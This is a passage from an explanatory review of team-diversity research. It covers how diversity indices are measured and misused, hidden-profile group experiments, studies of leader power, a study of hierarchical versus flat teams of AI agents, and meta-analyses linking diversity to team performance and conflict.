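To see whether this matters in practice, Sørensen followed 7,638 managers at American television stations between 1953 and 1988. A conventional analysis gave the usual result that managers were more likely to leave when their team's coefficient of variation in tenure was higher. Sørensen then entered the mean and the standard deviation separately. Each extra year of average tenure was associated with a departure rate about 5% lower, while the standard deviation had no statistically significant effect. The first result had come from the mean, because the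 coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean and so makes a team with low average tenure look more diverse.

A third analysis let the effect of the standard deviation vary with the mean. The coefficient of variation implies that a given spread matters less as average tenure rises, but in this analysis it mattered more. Sørensen had no theory to explain this, and suggested that a wide spread in a long-serving team may reflect a few newcomers among veterans. Results from one industry cannot overturn the other studies that link differences in tenure to turnover. They do show that when a study reports only the coefficient of variation, readers cannot tell whether differences in tenure had any effect.

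The coefficient of variation is wrong for questionnaire scales because their numbering is arbitrary. If the four teams above were scored from 1 to 8 instead of 0 to 7, the one-high team's coefficient would fall from 2.65 to 1.23, even though everyone's answers were the same. Dawson mentions a 2007 study that used the index for management teams' skills, rated from 1 to 5, and a 2004 study that used it for education, coded from 1 for some school to 8 for a doctorate.

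Even for money, the Gini coefficient can rank teams wrongly on disparity when nobody can have zero. In *Some Common Indexes of Group Diversity*, Solanas, Selvam and colleagues consider ten employees whose salaries must lie between $25,000 and $60,000. The coefficient is 0.11 if one earns the maximum and nine the minimum, which is the pattern of greatest disparity, but 0.21 if five earn each amount. They conclude that with a floor above zero the coefficient no longer measures disparity in Harrison and Klein's sense. The coefficient of variation has the same fault here, at 0.37 for the first team and 0.41 for the second.

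To fix this, they first subtract the minimum from every salary, which gives Gini coefficients of 0.90 and 0.50 and restores the expected order. But this assumes that employees compare only what they earn above the minimum. Someone who thinks employees compare whole salaries could reasonably keep the original figures and accept that one high earner on $60,000 does not hold very much of the total.

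### Controlling for the mean

Even with the right index, researchers still have to account for the team's mean. A team's average commitment, for instance, can affect its work at any level of separation. Harrison and Klein therefore want the mean included in the same statistical model, so that the effect of separation is estimated among teams with similar averages. The mean also belongs in models of disparity, because a team with unequal pay may also be a well-paid team.

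On a scale with fixed ends, the mean limits how large the standard deviation can be. On the scale from 0 to 7, the limit is √(M(7 − M)), where M is the mean. This is 3.50 when the mean is 3.5 but only 2.32 when the mean is 6.125. The one-low team has the largest standard deviation possible for its mean. Teams with very high or very low means will therefore show little separation, however their members' scores are distributed.

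Dawson describes an index of agreement, proposed by Brown and Hauenstein in 2005, that allows for this by comparing a team's variance with the largest variance possible at its mean. However, the one-low team and the split team count as equally divided on that index. For anyone who believes that two blocs of four are worse than one dissenter, the standard deviation is the better choice, with the mean as a control.

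### Adding up different kinds of diversity

Some studies add several indices together and report "overall diversity". Suppose a researcher rescales an index of variety in profession and an index of separation in values to run from 0 to 1, then adds them. A team with eight professions and identical values scores 1 + 0, and a team of eight economists in two hostile camps scores 0 + 1. The totals are equal, but Harrison and Klein's theory predicts that the first team will do well and the second badly. Across many such teams, the effects would cancel out, and the researcher would conclude that diversity makes no difference.

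Sums can mislead within a single type too. Solanas, Manolov and colleagues measured five personality traits in sixteen groups of four people. They used an index of dissimilarity that is 0 when all members have the same score and 1 when they are split between the ends of the scale. In the group they present in detail, dissimilarity was 0.17 for extraversion, which is lower than random answers would probably produce, but 0.47 for neuroticism. The average over all five traits is about 0.28, which doesn't show this difference. The researchers accept a combined score only when the scales are correlated measures of one underlying quality, such as several tests of reasoning.

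A sum of indices also doesn't show how attributes line up. In the first of the two teams of psychologists and economists described earlier, seniority coincided with discipline. In the second, both disciplines had members at each level of seniority. Blau's index is 0.50 for both discipline and seniority in each team, so the sum is 1.00 for both teams, although only the first has a faultline.

*Quantitative metrics for trait and identity distributions* (Hoogstra, Slyman and Sandstede, 2025) analyses two measures that cover several attributes at once. Intersecting diversity is the probability that two random draws from a group differ in at least one attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Shared identity is the average fraction of attributes that two draws share. Intersecting diversity is 0.67 in the team with the faultline and 1.00 in the other, while shared identity is 0.50 in both.

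Hoogstra and colleagues proved that the two measures trade off, so no group can have the most of both, and that any level of intersecting diversity has a minimum level of shared identity. A group reaches that minimum when any two members who differ in one attribute differ in all of them, which is a perfect faultline. For an intersecting diversity of 0.67 in these teams, the minimum is 0.50. The first team's shared identity is exactly 0.50, and identifying its faultline takes both numbers.

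### Blau or entropy, Gini or Gini–Simpson

Blau's index and entropy usually rank teams in the same order, and Harrison and Klein recommend either. The two indices can disagree when some categories have only one member. A team of four psychologists, three economists and a linguist scores 0.59 on Blau's index and 0.97 on entropy. A team of five psychologists, an economist, a linguist and a physician scores 0.56 and 1.07. The first team scores higher on Blau's index because its members are more evenly divided, and the second scores higher on entropy because it has one more profession.

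Dawson also concludes, in general terms, that entropy is more sensitive to the arrival of a small minority, while Blau's index is more sensitive to departures from an even division. If a lone physician can supply all the medical knowledge a team needs, entropy seems the better choice.

One study also chose its index for a bad reason, a confusion over names. Ecologists call Blau's index the Gini–Simpson index, and a 1995 chapter by Tsui, Egan and Xin called it the Gini index. The chapter then cited Allison for the claim that the index is oversensitive to certain distributions. In 2006, Foo, Sin and Yiong rejected Blau's index for this reason. Dawson checked Allison's article and found that it never discusses Blau's index. Allison's remark was about the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality.

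Blau's index and the Gini coefficient are easy to confuse and have nearly opposite meanings. In the table of four teams, 0.875 is both Blau's index for the even team, where everybody is different, and the Gini coefficient for the one-high team, where seven of the eight members are the same. A reported "Gini index of 0.875" for a team of eight could refer to either. Leydesdorff also passes on a warning that the Gini coefficient is not a measure of variety.

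### Teams of different sizes

Suppose a company hires at random from a large pool that is half engineers and half designers. The probability that two people from the pool have different professions is 0.50, which is Blau's index for the pool. A team of three will be all of one profession a quarter of the time, with an index of 0, and will otherwise be divided two to one, with an index of 0.44. The expected index is 0.33 for a team of three and 0.45 for a team of ten, so the larger team looks more diverse on average even though the company hired both in the same way.

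This is because Blau's index lets the same person be drawn twice, which counts as no difference. In a team of three, the second draw is the same person as the first a third of the time. In a team of ten, this happens a tenth of the time. Biemann and Kearney (2010), in *Size does matter*, showed with simulated data that all six common indices have a bias of this kind when a study includes teams of different sizes. If large teams also perform differently for an unrelated reason, such as bigger budgets, the study may attribute an effect of team size to diversity.

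Multiplying Blau's index by n/(n − 1) corrects its bias, bringing the expected value to 0.50 for teams of three and of ten. The corrected index is the share of all pairs whose members differ, which for the split team is 16 out of 28, or 0.57. The usual correction for the standard deviation, dividing the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n, removes only part of the bias. Dawson observes that many statistical programs divide by n − 1 automatically and that authors seldom say which version they used. Dawson also notes that there is no exact correction for entropy.

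Biemann and Kearney recommend always correcting for team size in studies of real organisations, but Dawson disagrees. A team of six with six professions has a Blau's index of 0.83, and a team of eight with eight professions has 0.875. After correction, both score 1. If variety helps because it gives a team more knowledge to draw on, the correction removes a real difference, since the team of eight has more knowledge.

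Whether to correct the index depends on whether the team is treated as a sample. A researcher who uses the team to learn about the pool a company hires from is making an estimate, and should correct the index. A researcher who has data on every member and wants to know how that team works has nothing to estimate, so it seems better to leave the index uncorrected and include team size as a separate variable.

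Team size also determines which scores are possible. Blau's index is highest when members are divided among the categories as equally as possible. Four people cannot divide equally among three categories, so their maximum is 0.625, not the 0.667 that the formula 1 − 1/k gives. Similarly, an odd number of people cannot split equally between the two ends of a scale, which lowers their maximum standard deviation. On a personality scale from 0 to 48, an even-sized team can have a standard deviation of 24, but a team of three can reach only 22.63. For an odd-sized team of n people, the maximum is half the length of the scale multiplied by √(1 − 1/n²). Solanas, Selvam and colleagues worked out the attainable maxima for all six indices.

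They suggest dividing each index by its attainable maximum, so that a team scores 1 when it is as diverse as a team of its size can be. A later preprint, *Why Diversity Measures Are Not Comparable (and How to Fix It)*, extends the idea to Dawson's larger set of indices and puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A common scale makes the numbers easier to read, but a separation of 0.5 need not have the same effect on a team as a variety of 0.5.

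Rescaling also doesn't help if the index measures the wrong type of diversity. *Let’s Fix Diversity Measurement for Continuous Variables*, a preprint that reviews 95 papers on age or tenure and team performance, found that most of the hypotheses were about variety but the measures did not match them. It proposes a new index for continuous attributes, based on how much of the scale a team covers and how evenly.

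Dividing Blau's index by its attainable maximum and correcting it for bias give very different results in small teams. A team of two engineers and a designer has a raw index of 0.44, which becomes 0.67 when corrected for bias and 1.00 when divided by the maximum. The average of the corrected figure over many teams estimates how mixed the company's hiring pool is. The value of 1.00 means that this team of three could not have been more evenly mixed.

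## What experiments with assembled groups show

An index can rank teams by diversity, but it doesn't show whether diversity changed how well they worked. A manager may put people from many professions on a project because it is hard, and varied teams will then fail more often even if variety does no harm. In an experiment, researchers assemble the groups themselves, and if they assign people at random, a reliable difference in results comes from whatever they varied. But most of these experiments are unrealistic, because the groups were students who spent an hour or two in a room on an invented problem.

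### Dividing the same facts among members

Variety should help most when no member of a team could find the right answer alone. Stasser and Titus created this situation in a laboratory for *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). All members of a group knew some of the same facts, and each also knew facts that nobody else did. Each member's initial facts favoured the wrong option, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists now call this a hidden profile.

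Stasser and Titus asked psychology students in groups of four to choose a student body president from three fictional candidates. Other students had already rated how attractive the candidates' qualities and policies were. By those ratings, Candidate A was the best, with eight attractive qualities or policies, four neutral ones and four unattractive ones. Candidates B and C each had four attractive, eight neutral and four unattractive ones. The researchers distributed this information in three ways.

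- In 18 groups, every member read everything.
- In 21 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Each also read all of B's good points and just one of the bad ones.
- In another 18 groups, two members read a selection that favoured B, and two read one that favoured C.

When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose Candidate A. Among the groups with divided information, one never reached a decision, and only 18% of the other 38 chose A, even though the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

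Each group as a whole had the same information, but the groups differed in how many members knew each fact, so the difference of 65 percentage points does not show that variety made their decisions worse by that amount. Few employers can choose a team in which everybody knows everything, so it is more useful to compare a group's decision with what its members would have chosen alone. In the 21 groups that leaned towards B, 25% of members preferred A before the discussion, and 24% of the groups then chose A. Although each member had three colleagues with new and relevant facts, the groups chose no better than their members would have alone.

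This was a limited kind of variety, because members had different facts but not different training. That should have made sharing easier than in Team V, the team of eight professions, since any student can understand a fact about a candidate's policy on dormitories. But these students couldn't tell who held which facts, whereas the linguist in Team V knows whom to ask about medicine.

### Why separate knowledge goes unused

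Stasser and Titus attributed the failure to two causes, neither of which requires anyone to be secretive or lazy. If each of four members has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), but a fact known to only one will come up 50% of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so they leave out facts that count against it. In a hidden profile, the most important facts are often known to only one person and count against the option that person prefers.

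The decisions fit this account. Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 52 chose the candidate with the most support at the start, or one of two who were tied. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information had begun with at least two members who favoured A. In the groups with divided information, members remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, although most members had already read those points.

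Stasser and Titus inferred what happened in the discussions from such memory tests. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, filmed groups of three and counted the facts they mentioned. The groups brought up 79% of the facts that everyone knew and 55% of those that only one member knew. They also repeated the shared facts more often. In one group, the members named their favourites, found that they agreed, and ended the discussion without mentioning a single fact.

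Groups seem to gain little from discussing what every member already knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone knew than about unshared ones, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed.

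Better discussion may not be enough, because people stick to a mistaken first preference even when they work alone. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* tested a remedy and found that participants who listed and organised all the information about the options were more likely to identify the best and worst ones. Another remedy changes the discussion itself. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using a formal advocacy procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely.

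How well members know one another also affects group decisions. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked three-person groups to identify the suspect in a case. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When the researchers divided the critical clues among the members, groups did better if at least two of the three members knew each other. The researchers suggest that strangers added up their individual opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. If so, the value of variety depends partly on how comfortable members are with one another, which Harrison and Klein expect separation to reduce. But people who know each other do not necessarily agree, so this experiment provides little evidence about separation itself.

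### Starting from different preferences

Disagreement did not help groups choose A, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to. They reasoned that if two wanted B and two wanted C, the members would have to argue, and the argument might reveal the merits of A. Only 12% of the groups with conflicting information chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose information consistently favoured B, a difference small enough to be chance. However, the researchers had influenced preferences only by handing out different facts, and in the groups they meant to split evenly between B and C, 46% of members preferred B, 33% preferred C and 21% preferred A.

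In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001), Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose one of three candidates for a professorship. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, half the groups chose the best candidate when each member preferred a different one, compared with 5% when the members were split two to one and none when they all agreed. But when three people each prefer a different candidate, one of them must prefer the best one, so those groups may have succeeded because they had an advocate for that candidate rather than because they disagreed.

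In their 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a fourth candidate. They asked 447 students to choose a pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student read only six facts about each candidate, and saw three strengths and three weaknesses for C and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others. In trial runs, 87% of students with all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those with only some.

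The students memorised their facts, wrote down whom they preferred and then handed back the sheets. The researchers used these preferences to form groups of three. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision, and members of successful groups could win a music voucher in a raffle. The researchers lost 14 groups to faulty video recordings, which left 135.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
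|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Not sorted by preference (every member had all the facts) | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody favoured the right answer, although an advocate for the right answer helped more. The evidence that disagreement helps without such an advocate is not strong. By the researchers' test, a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. With Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, the figure is 6 or 7 times in 100, just above the usual limit of 5.

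The recordings show how the effect could have come about, which makes it more believable. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed. They mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%, and their members learned nearly twice as many new facts from one another. Groups that disagreed couldn't decide just by naming their favourites, so they had to give reasons, and they mentioned facts about C in the process. In the researchers' analysis, the extra discussion of C accounted for the higher success rate.

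Groups split two to one succeeded 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members preferred different candidates succeeded 43% of the time, so having one dissenter apparently helped as much as having all three members disagree.

This evidence counts against the broad version of the prediction that separation harms performance, in which any difference of opinion makes a team perform worse. It tests Harrison and Klein's own prediction only indirectly, partly because the researchers varied which of four candidates each member preferred, and four candidates do not form a scale with two opposite ends. Three people with three favourites have the highest possible variety of preferences (0.67 on Blau's index), but they are not split into two hostile camps.

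The researchers also designed the experiment so that, except among students who had all the facts, every group that began in agreement agreed on a wrong answer. The students with all the facts mostly agreed on C from the start, and all their groups chose C. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement can rescue a group from a shared mistake, but not that a team which is already right would gain from a dissenter. This is a problem for the assumption that only the distance between members' views matters, and not what those views are. A group unanimous for A and a group unanimous for C may be equally harmonious, but only the second will make the right decision.

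Harrison and Klein's argument also depends on the gradual loss of liking and trust. These students had no personal stake in which pilot the airline hired, and they didn't have to work together the following week. In Team S, half the members despise the research methods that the other half have built their careers on. A good 26-minute argument about pilots does not show how those eight people would get on after a year.

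The way the researchers formed the groups is another weakness. Whenever they could, they formed groups whose members agreed, since these were the hardest to find, and they had to build the groups with an advocate around the few students who already preferred C. A student who saw C's merits from partial information may have been a better judge of candidates. That could explain some of the jump from 26% to 62%, but it cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of group in which everyone was wrong.

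### A leader who feels powerful

The prediction for disparity is that people of low rank keep quiet and the team loses what they know. In three experiments on this, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013, *When Power Makes Others Speechless*) had some team leaders write a few sentences about a time when they had power over another person. The other leaders wrote about a trip to the supermarket in the second experiment and nothing in the first and third. The exercise made leaders feel more powerful but gave them no more pay or authority than the other leaders.

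| Teams compared | Task | Result when the leader felt powerful | Result with other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teams, most of five people | Simulated climb of Mount Everest | 59% of goals reached | 76% of goals reached |
| 24 teams of three | Murder mystery | 25% of teams correct | 75% of teams correct |
| 18 teams of four | Choice of a chief financial officer | 0% of teams correct | 56% of teams correct |

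Leaders who felt powerful talked more. In the first experiment, teammates estimated that these leaders took up 33% of the talking time, compared with 19% for the other leaders, which is close to an equal share (20%) in a team of five. The same pattern appeared in the murder mystery (42% against 33%, in teams of three) and in the choice of a financial officer (35% against 24%, in teams of four). Teams whose leaders felt powerful also rated either the leader or the team's communication as less open.

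The last two tasks were hidden profiles, so they test Harrison and Klein's conjecture that disparity can keep a team from using its variety. In the murder mystery, every team had the same information between its members, including eight clues that were each known to only one member. Members of teams whose leader felt powerful reported coming across an average of 4.2 of those eight clues in the discussion, compared with 5.4 in teams whose leader had written about groceries.

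Rank alone did not have this effect. In another 24 murder mystery teams, the person who did the writing exercise wore an ordinary name tag instead of one marked "LEADER". Whether that person wrote about power or groceries made no reliable difference, and 55% of teams in one group and 62% in the other found the murderer. Teammates found people who had written about power slightly more domineering, with or without the title, but apparently deferred only to those with the title. Teams whose titled leader had written about groceries did best of the four kinds, though with about a dozen teams of each kind this may be luck.

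Telling leaders that every member has something unique to contribute may also prevent the harm. Tost and colleagues did this with the leaders of 20 further teams in their third experiment. Success rates were 50% and 60%, and leaders who felt powerful did not reliably harm their teams. However, the evidence that the instruction made the difference does not meet the usual statistical standard.

Tost and colleagues compared teams in which they had made one person feel powerful with teams in which they had made nobody feel powerful. To find out whether the disparity itself causes the harm, they would also need teams in which everyone feels powerful. Those teams would have no disparity in felt power, but they might do even worse, with several people trying to dominate the discussion at once.

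The data in this article also call for some caution. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research*, a group of Gino's co-authors set up the Many Co-Authors project to help address concerns about their joint work with her. The project asked them whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data for each study, and its entry for this article lists her as involved in all three studies. Nobody has vetted the answers, and her involvement is not evidence that anything is wrong with the data. But a replication by other researchers would be more useful than usual here.

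Tost and colleagues cite two reviews, by Anderson and Brown (2010) and by Halevy, Chou and Galinsky (2011), as evidence that hierarchy can also help teams by motivating people and increasing coordination and cooperation. Their own experiments were unlikely to show these benefits, because success depended mainly on members sharing what they knew. They suggest that a commanding leader might do better in a crisis, or on a complicated task where members have distinct skills and the leader knows who is good at what. A surgical team in an emergency, for example, needs somebody to decide who does what next and may gain little from hearing every opinion first. The three experiments did not test that kind of work, so their results don't establish whether hierarchy helps or harms teams in general.

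### Hierarchy and variety together in teams of AI agents

Most of these experiments varied one kind of difference at a time. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) varied hierarchy and demographic variety together, but in teams of AI agents. Each agent was a small language model that exchanged text with copies of itself. In flat teams, the agents read one another's answers, revised their own and took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions, collected the answers and made the final decision, even against the majority.

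Flat teams were more accurate by 5.26 percentage points on average. They had a clear advantage on two sets of common-sense questions, but not on questions about social situations or in detecting veiled hate speech. The size of the average gap is uncertain because the accuracies listed for the individual models give a figure of about 8 points.

The researchers introduced demographic variety through personas, short descriptions that gave each agent a gender, age, ethnicity and type of occupation. Compared with agents without personas, accuracy fell by 1.35 points in flat teams and by 0.3 in hierarchical ones. The fall could come from the descriptions themselves instead of the differences between them. This is plausible because, in a separate test, a full persona lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 0.91 points on average, with wide variation. The results for hierarchies also conflict.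 Personas lowered accuracy on most tasks in one set of tests, but in another they raised it on all four tasks in teams with a single layer of subordinates.

Muralidharan and colleagues ranked teams from low to high diversity using what they call "Gini's Index", citing an article on measures of inequality. In their methods section, they describe the index only as capturing variation across demographic dimensions. Because gender and ethnicity are categories, not amounts, the researchers presumably used the Gini–Simpson index (Blau's index), in which case they cited a source for the wrong formula.

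Even with these problems fixed, the experiment would be weak evidence about people. The members of a team were copies of one model, so they had no variety of knowledge to pool, even when one was described as an elderly blue-collar worker. No agent had a career to protect or a grudge against its leader. The hierarchy also restricted communication much more than a typical office does. Subordinates never saw one another's answers, and after the first round the leader had to keep each instruction under ten words.

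## What field studies and meta-analyses show

In most of the experiments, strangers pooled facts for an hour or so. Field researchers instead study teams that work together for months or years, and check whether the more diverse ones perform better. Meta-analyses of these studies estimate the average effect and how much it varies between settings. They usually express the effect as a correlation. A correlation of 0.1 means diversity accounts for 1% of the variance in performance. At that correlation, about 53 of every 100 teams with above-average diversity would perform above average, compared with 47 of every 100 less diverse teams.

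### Studies sorted by type

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) summarises two meta-analyses that sorted their studies by Harrison and Klein's three types. In one, Bell and colleagues (2011) combined 92 studies from 1980 to 2009. Teams whose members came from different functions, such as marketing and engineering, did slightly better than others, and there was weaker evidence of the same for educational background. None of these correlations with performance was above 0.1. The benefit was largest in design and product development teams, as a theory of variety would predict.

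Differences in gender and ethnicity were associated with worse performance, especially on innovation. This association appeared in field studies but not in laboratory studies. Laboratory groups may break up before members start to avoid one another, or the workplaces with mixed teams may have had other problems.

Bell and colleagues could compare all three types of diversity for age. The average correlations with performance were 0.04 for separation, 0.01 for variety and −0.04 for disparity, and each estimate was compatible with zero.

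Wei and colleagues (2015) combined 137 studies of demographic diversity in a Chinese-language article that English-speaking researchers have mostly ignored. They found a correlation of 0.07 between variety and team performance, and no significant link for separation (−0.04) or disparity (0.00). The correlation was higher for variety than for separation, as Harrison and Klein would expect, but the difference is small. Of every 100 teams with above-average diversity, about 52 would perform above average if the correlation were 0.07, and about 49 if it were −0.04. Harrison and Klein also expect disparity to do harm, but these studies showed no sign of that.

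Wallrich and colleagues criticize most earlier meta-analyses for testing many possible moderators (features of a study that might change the effect) one at a time on little data. In a 2012 meta-analysis by van Dijk and colleagues, half of these tests used 13 results or fewer. With so little data, false positives and missed effects could easily outnumber real discoveries.

### A test with 2,638 results

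Wallrich and colleagues therefore collected far more data. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the plan before they began systematic data collection. They searched in 13 languages, found about 50,000 separate sources and kept 615 reports, which contained 2,638 correlations between diversity and performance. They left out pairs, teams of more than about 25 people and most student teams. Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, so "team performance" often means how well a whole company did.

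The average correlation between team diversity and performance was 0.024, with a plausible range of 0.015 to 0.033, which is reliably above zero but extremely small. Of every 100 teams with above-average diversity, about 51 would perform above average. The researchers had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter, and the correlations for all three broad groups of attributes fell below that limit.

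| Attributes | Results | Average correlation with performance | Range expected to cover 80% of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic (such as gender, age, ethnicity) | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive (such as degree subject, values, personality) | 747 | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related (function, tenure) | 786 | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

Personal values are the clearest example of separation among these attributes, and Harrison and Klein would expect a negative correlation between differences in values and team performance. Wallrich and colleagues found no significant correlation, and their data ruled out one as strong as −0.1. This is evidence against the idea that differences in values regularly damage performance by a noticeable amount. It is weaker evidence about a team like Team S, with half its members at each extreme, because few real teams are likely to be so divided,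 and a correlation calculated from mildly divided teams can miss the effect of maximum separation.

The ranges in the table matter as much as the averages, because some studies link diversity to clearly better performance and others to clearly worse, even when they examine nearly the same subject. For example, Wallrich and colleagues cite one study that linked ethnic diversity in US federal agencies to better performance and another that linked it to worse.

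About 92% of this variation was between results from the same sample of teams, and less than 2% was between samples. So the result seems to depend much more on which attribute or outcome the researchers measured than on which teams they studied. This fits Harrison and Klein's argument that a team is diverse only in some particular attribute. But do their types explain which results are positive and which are negative?

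Wallrich and colleagues predicted, before collecting the data, that diversity would correlate more positively with team performance when studies measured it as variety than when they measured it as separation. The data did not support the prediction. The distinction between variety and separation explained 0.04% of the variation among the correlations. Even the top of the plausible range, 0.76%, was far below the 5% that the researchers had set as the minimum that would matter.

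### Why the comparison was weak

Wallrich and colleagues call their own comparison of variety measures with separation measures a "weak test". Researchers usually choose an index to suit the data they have. They use Blau's index for categories such as function, and the standard deviation or the coefficient of variation for quantities such as age. The comparison is therefore largely between function and age. Each kind of measure supplied at least a tenth of the results only for educational level, tenure and age.

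Of these three, only tenure showed a hint of the predicted difference. The average correlation was 0.092 for variety and 0.027 for separation, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. This result may be misleading where studies used the coefficient of variation, which rises as average tenure falls. If teams with longer average tenure perform better, the coefficient will make differences in tenure look harmful, or less helpful than they are, and variety will look better by comparison.

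The article's definitions are another problem. In introducing the prediction, Wallrich and colleagues describe variety as the number of categories or the range of values in a team, and separation as the relative shares of the categories or the standard deviation. But Blau's index is calculated from category shares, and Harrison and Klein assign it to variety. If the coders had followed the introduction literally, they would have counted Blau's index as separation. The test would then have been close to meaningless, because the index supplied 36% of all the results.

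They probably did not do this, because the results section lists entropy alongside Blau's index as a common measure of variety, and the discussion also calls Blau's index a measure of variety. Wallrich and colleagues' decision to count the coefficient of variation as separation is harder to justify, since Harrison and Klein assign it to disparity. The coefficient of variation supplied 16.1% of all the results and the standard deviation 13.5%, so more than half of the data from the two main "separation" indices came from an index of inequality.

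For gender, no choice between these indices could have helped. Suppose a study records two genders, scores men as 0 and women as 1, and the share of women in a team is p. The square of the standard deviation is p(1 − p), and Blau's index is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², or 2p(1 − p). Blau's index is therefore always twice the squared standard deviation, so both indices rank teams in the same order. In the roughly 420 results on gender, which made up 38% of the demographic data, the label "variety" or "separation" reflects only the formula used.

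The largest difficulty is that choosing an index does not establish whether a difference is separation, variety or disparity, so it cannot replace the within-team check that Harrison and Klein recommend. Wallrich and colleagues report that the studies' methods sections seemed to cite Harrison and Klein's article more often than any other. Yet many researchers took from it only the rule that amounts and categories need different formulas, so the index often did not match their theory. For example, some who worried that ethnic groups would form camps, which is a concern about separation, still used Blau's index, which measures variety.

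The null result is therefore good evidence about diversity indices but poor evidence about separation and variety as types. It still counts slightly against the typology, because if variety usually helped a great deal and separation usually did great harm, even a test this blunt should have shown some difference. The result has no bearing on whether disparity harms performance, because Wallrich and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at inequality in status, authority or pay.

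The results support the typology slightly more when sorted by attribute instead of by index. Differences in function, degree subject and nationality had small positive correlations with performance, while differences in age, ethnicity, educational level and values had no significant correlation with it. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that the first set reflects different bodies of knowledge and the second reflects social identity. This reading is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. They also admit that gender and tenure don't fit the pattern, since both had positive correlations.

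### The kind of work and the kind of evidence

Variety should matter most when a team needs ideas, and the results tend to support this. The average correlation between diversity and team outcomes was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. It was 0.056 for creative and innovative outcomes and 0.020 for other outcomes. Differences in job and cognitive attributes were also more positively related to outcomes when tasks were complex, but demographic differences were not. All of these average correlations were below 0.1.

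Joshi and Roh, whose 2009 review reported more discord over gender in mostly male settings, combined 39 studies of 8,757 teams in real organisations for *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*. The average effects were very small, but they doubled or tripled once the researchers took account of industry, occupation and features of the team. Even when tripled, an effect of 0.04 is only 0.12.

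The two meta-analyses differ on whether the effects of diversity change with time. According to Wallrich and colleagues' summary, Joshi and Roh found that demographic differences did more harm in teams that stayed together longer or whose members depended more on one another. Wallrich and colleagues, with about twenty times as many results, found no reliable effect of either. This fits poorly with Harrison and Klein's account of separation, in which disagreement reduces trust over months. But Wallrich and colleagues tested whether time changes the effect of diversity in general. Time could make separation more harmful and variety more useful, and the two changes might cancel out.

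Some of the averages may also be slightly wrong. Published work reported significant negative correlations between demographic diversity and performance only about a third as often as the researchers' model predicted, so the true demographic average could be below 0.014. Job-related diversity also looked better, and demographic diversity worse, when people rated performance than when it was measured objectively. The ratings may partly reflect what raters believe about diverse teams.

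An ordinary correlation also assumes that each extra unit of diversity has the same effect. That assumption may be badly wrong for a team that goes from unity to two camps and then to many small factions. If the two-camp team does worst, performance falls and then rises, and the correlation could be zero. Of the 534 English-language reports, only 33 tested for a curve of any kind. Most of the reports that predicted a curve claimed at least partial support for it, but only one properly checked that the curve changed direction.

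### Conflict and cooperation

Performance has many causes, so an effect of separation might be easier to see in how members treat one another. Triana and colleagues (2021) combined 94 studies of differences in personality, values and culture, which researchers call deep-level diversity. As Wallrich and colleagues report, these differences had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01). They correlated with more conflict (0.14), less constructive teamwork (−0.13) and lower levels of shared attitudes that help a team (−0.09). Harrison and Klein predict the direction of all three results for separation, although culture does not fit neatly into that type.

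Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They found that more demographically diverse teams showed more social categorisation, the habit of sorting colleagues into "us" and "them". This fits the results of the minimal-group experiments, although experimenters did not invent the divisions in these teams.

*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) helps estimate how much the extra conflict harms teams. It combines 268 samples of teams whose members reported on their own conflicts, and it distinguishes four kinds of conflict.

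| Kind of conflict | What members clash over | Samples | Average correlation with performance | Range expected to cover 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The content and goals of the work | 211 | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
| Relationship | Personal incompatibilities | 204 | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| Process | How to do the work and who does what | 40 | −0.33 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Status | Relative standing in the team | 15 | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

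These figures include a correction for imprecise measurement, and without it they would be smaller by roughly a quarter or more. They are still much larger than the figures for diversity itself.

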